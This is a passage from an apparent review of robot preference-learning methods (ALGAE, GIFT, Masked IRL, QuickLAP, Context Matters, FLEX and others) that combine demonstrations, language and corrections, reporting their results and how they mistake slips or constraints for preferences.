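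Peng and colleagues scored the robot's paths from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. When they moved the relevant object to a new place, ALGAE scored 1.00 in all three simulated grids. With a simulated robot arm, it scored 0.93 when the person cared about the distance to a laptop but only 0.53 when they cared about the distance to a human. A language model that wrote the reward function without seeing any demonstrations scored 0.61 and 0.53 on the same two tasks, so the demonstrations did not improve the score on the second. ALGAE also did better than the language model alone on a real Spot robot, with three demonstrations per task.

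ALGAE only partly accounts for chance. It estimates the weights with a version of the logit choice rule, which allows for slips. If a feature explains only a slip in one demonstration and doesn't fit the others, its weight should be small. But ALGAE's question to the language model labels the person's path correct and the robot's path incorrect, so the language model has to find a meaning in every slip. The method doesn't consider clumsiness or a mistake as an explanation for the difference. In the simulations, the loop stopped when the robot's path matched the demonstration on the true features, which a real robot would not know.

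*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) makes a similar comparison but focuses on how far to generalize. Someone who keeps a cup of coffee away from a laptop may want to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage, and a robot that learned only "avoid laptops" would miss this. The method uses a language model to describe the person's broader intent and then identify which unfamiliar objects fit it. If the intent is to pack art supplies, for example, molding clay should count as similar to a paintbrush, but a toothbrush should not. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the method worked better than matching objects by appearance or name, and it also worked on a physical robot arm.

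This could help a robot generalize from a drill to a laptop for the right reason. But the method contrasts paths it treats as preferred and non-preferred, so it still assumes that a preference caused the difference. A wrong inference could also do more damage than before, because the robot would apply it to every object that seems to fit.

### Combining behavior with words

People often say something while they demonstrate a task, even if it is vague. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the demonstration to clarify an instruction such as "stay away", which leaves out what to avoid. A language model compares the person's path with the shortest path between the same two points, then completes the instruction. If the person's path curves around a laptop, the completed instruction might be "stay away from the laptop".

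A language model then marks which parts of the robot's information matter for the completed instruction. Training penalizes the reward function if its output changes when random noise alters the other parts. This is more complicated than ignoring those parts completely, but it gives the robot a way to recover if the language model marked the wrong ones.

The language model completed the instruction correctly 76.4% of the time. Each test involved a single preference about whether to stay close to or far from a table, a laptop or a human, and the instruction left out either the object or the distance. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the distance was missing.

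With clear instructions, an earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as the whole method. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the chosen path and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with the whole method than with the earlier one.

The words also help avoid reading too much into chance movements. Someone who says "stay away" while curving around a laptop probably didn't leave the shortest path by accident. But people also say "stay away" because of false beliefs or physical limits, and the method doesn't involve asking them why.

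Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine words with physical corrections, such as a driver turning the wheel of a partly automated car. For each feature the robot tracks, a language model estimates how much the person's words suggest its weight should change, and how clear the words are. The robot then changes the weight by

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\phi + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

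where $\Delta\phi$ is how much the correction changed the feature, $\mu$ is the change suggested by the words, $\sigma^2$ is larger when the words are less clear, and $\Lambda$ is how firmly the robot holds its current estimate.

This formula helps when what a person says conflicts with what they do. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering toward it. Suppose the feature is distance from the obstacle, the steering gives $\Delta\phi = -1$, the words give $\mu = 1$, and $\Lambda$ is 1. If the words are clear, with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the weight rises by 0.82 and the robot learns to keep its distance. If they are vague, with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weight falls by 0.82 and the robot learns to go closer. A robot that learned only from the steering would learn to go closer in both cases.

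In one simulated driving task, the average error in the learned weights fell from 0.59 with physical corrections alone to 0.08 with QuickLAP. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but a version that updated the weights from words alone did equally well. In a study with 15 non-experts, whose words were less reliable than the simulated ones, QuickLAP made smaller errors than either words or corrections alone, and participants preferred it to both. The researchers showed participants what the car should do before they corrected it, so the study tested how well people could teach a given behavior, not whether the robot could discover the participants' own preferences.

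Of the methods described here, QuickLAP treats slips most explicitly. Its model of behavior also includes a term for effort, because people are reluctant to make large corrections, but this term does not depend on the person's preferences and drops out of the formula for updating the weights. Someone who turns the wheel only slightly because it is stiff would look like someone who cares only slightly. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that preferences stay fixed during each session, and they have not measured how well the method handles contradictory feedback in general.

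### Asking people and letting them correct the answer

Researchers have also reduced the need to infer preferences from behavior. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) starts from the idea that a person's wishes can change while their underlying preference stays the same. For example, when a stove heats up, a person may want the robot to keep farther away from it because distance now matters more for safety, even though they valued safety all along.

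The robot learns such patterns by showing a person two situations and asking in which one it better respects a particular feature. If the feature is distance from a laptop, for example, holding an empty cup near the laptop might be fine, but holding a full one there would not. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. In a study with 12 people, participants could use the method to teach a robot their own preferences.

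Because people answer questions instead of performing the task, their physical skill and effort no longer affect the evidence. Their answers can still reflect carelessness, false beliefs about what is dangerous, or how the robot asks. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also assume that the underlying preference is stable, so their method cannot test whether it changed.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that uses corrections in ordinary language as evidence of which features matter and demonstrations mainly to estimate how much they matter. If a person says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", a language model can add the laptop to the robot's list of features, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

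Seven simulated tests required different combinations of these edits. On the same scale from 0 to 1, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while ALGAE, which can only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve participants also rated FLEX higher than ALGAE at understanding what they meant, although the researchers had assigned the preferences they taught.

Removing features would let a robot that wrongly learned to avoid electronics drop the rule when someone corrected it. PLGA has no procedure for revising an inference after further experience. But FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to interpret corrections, and it works poorly for personal or counterintuitive preferences, for which evidence from the individual matters most.

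People can correct a mistaken inference most easily if they can see it. Outside robotics, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that choices reflect noise, habits and constraints as well as preferences, and they show people what a model has concluded from their choices. In their method, a language model lists possible reasons for choosing each option and groups them into about ten dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, the person sees a few conclusions in plain language and can accept, remove or change them.

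They tested this with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing between films. Limiting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of people's other choices, and participants' edits could improve those predictions further. Participants also liked the resulting descriptions of their preferences better. Because the choices were between options on a screen, the experiments did not test whether people would correct a model that mistook a physical limit for a preference.

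The same approach could help with the misread detour. PLGA would not display the conclusion "avoid electronics" because GPT-4 was confident in it. If the robot did display it, the person steering could reply that electronics are fine to step on and that they were trying to stop the robot from tripping. They might also agree with the conclusion just because it sounds sensible, so it would still help to put a block of wood on the floor and watch which way they steer.
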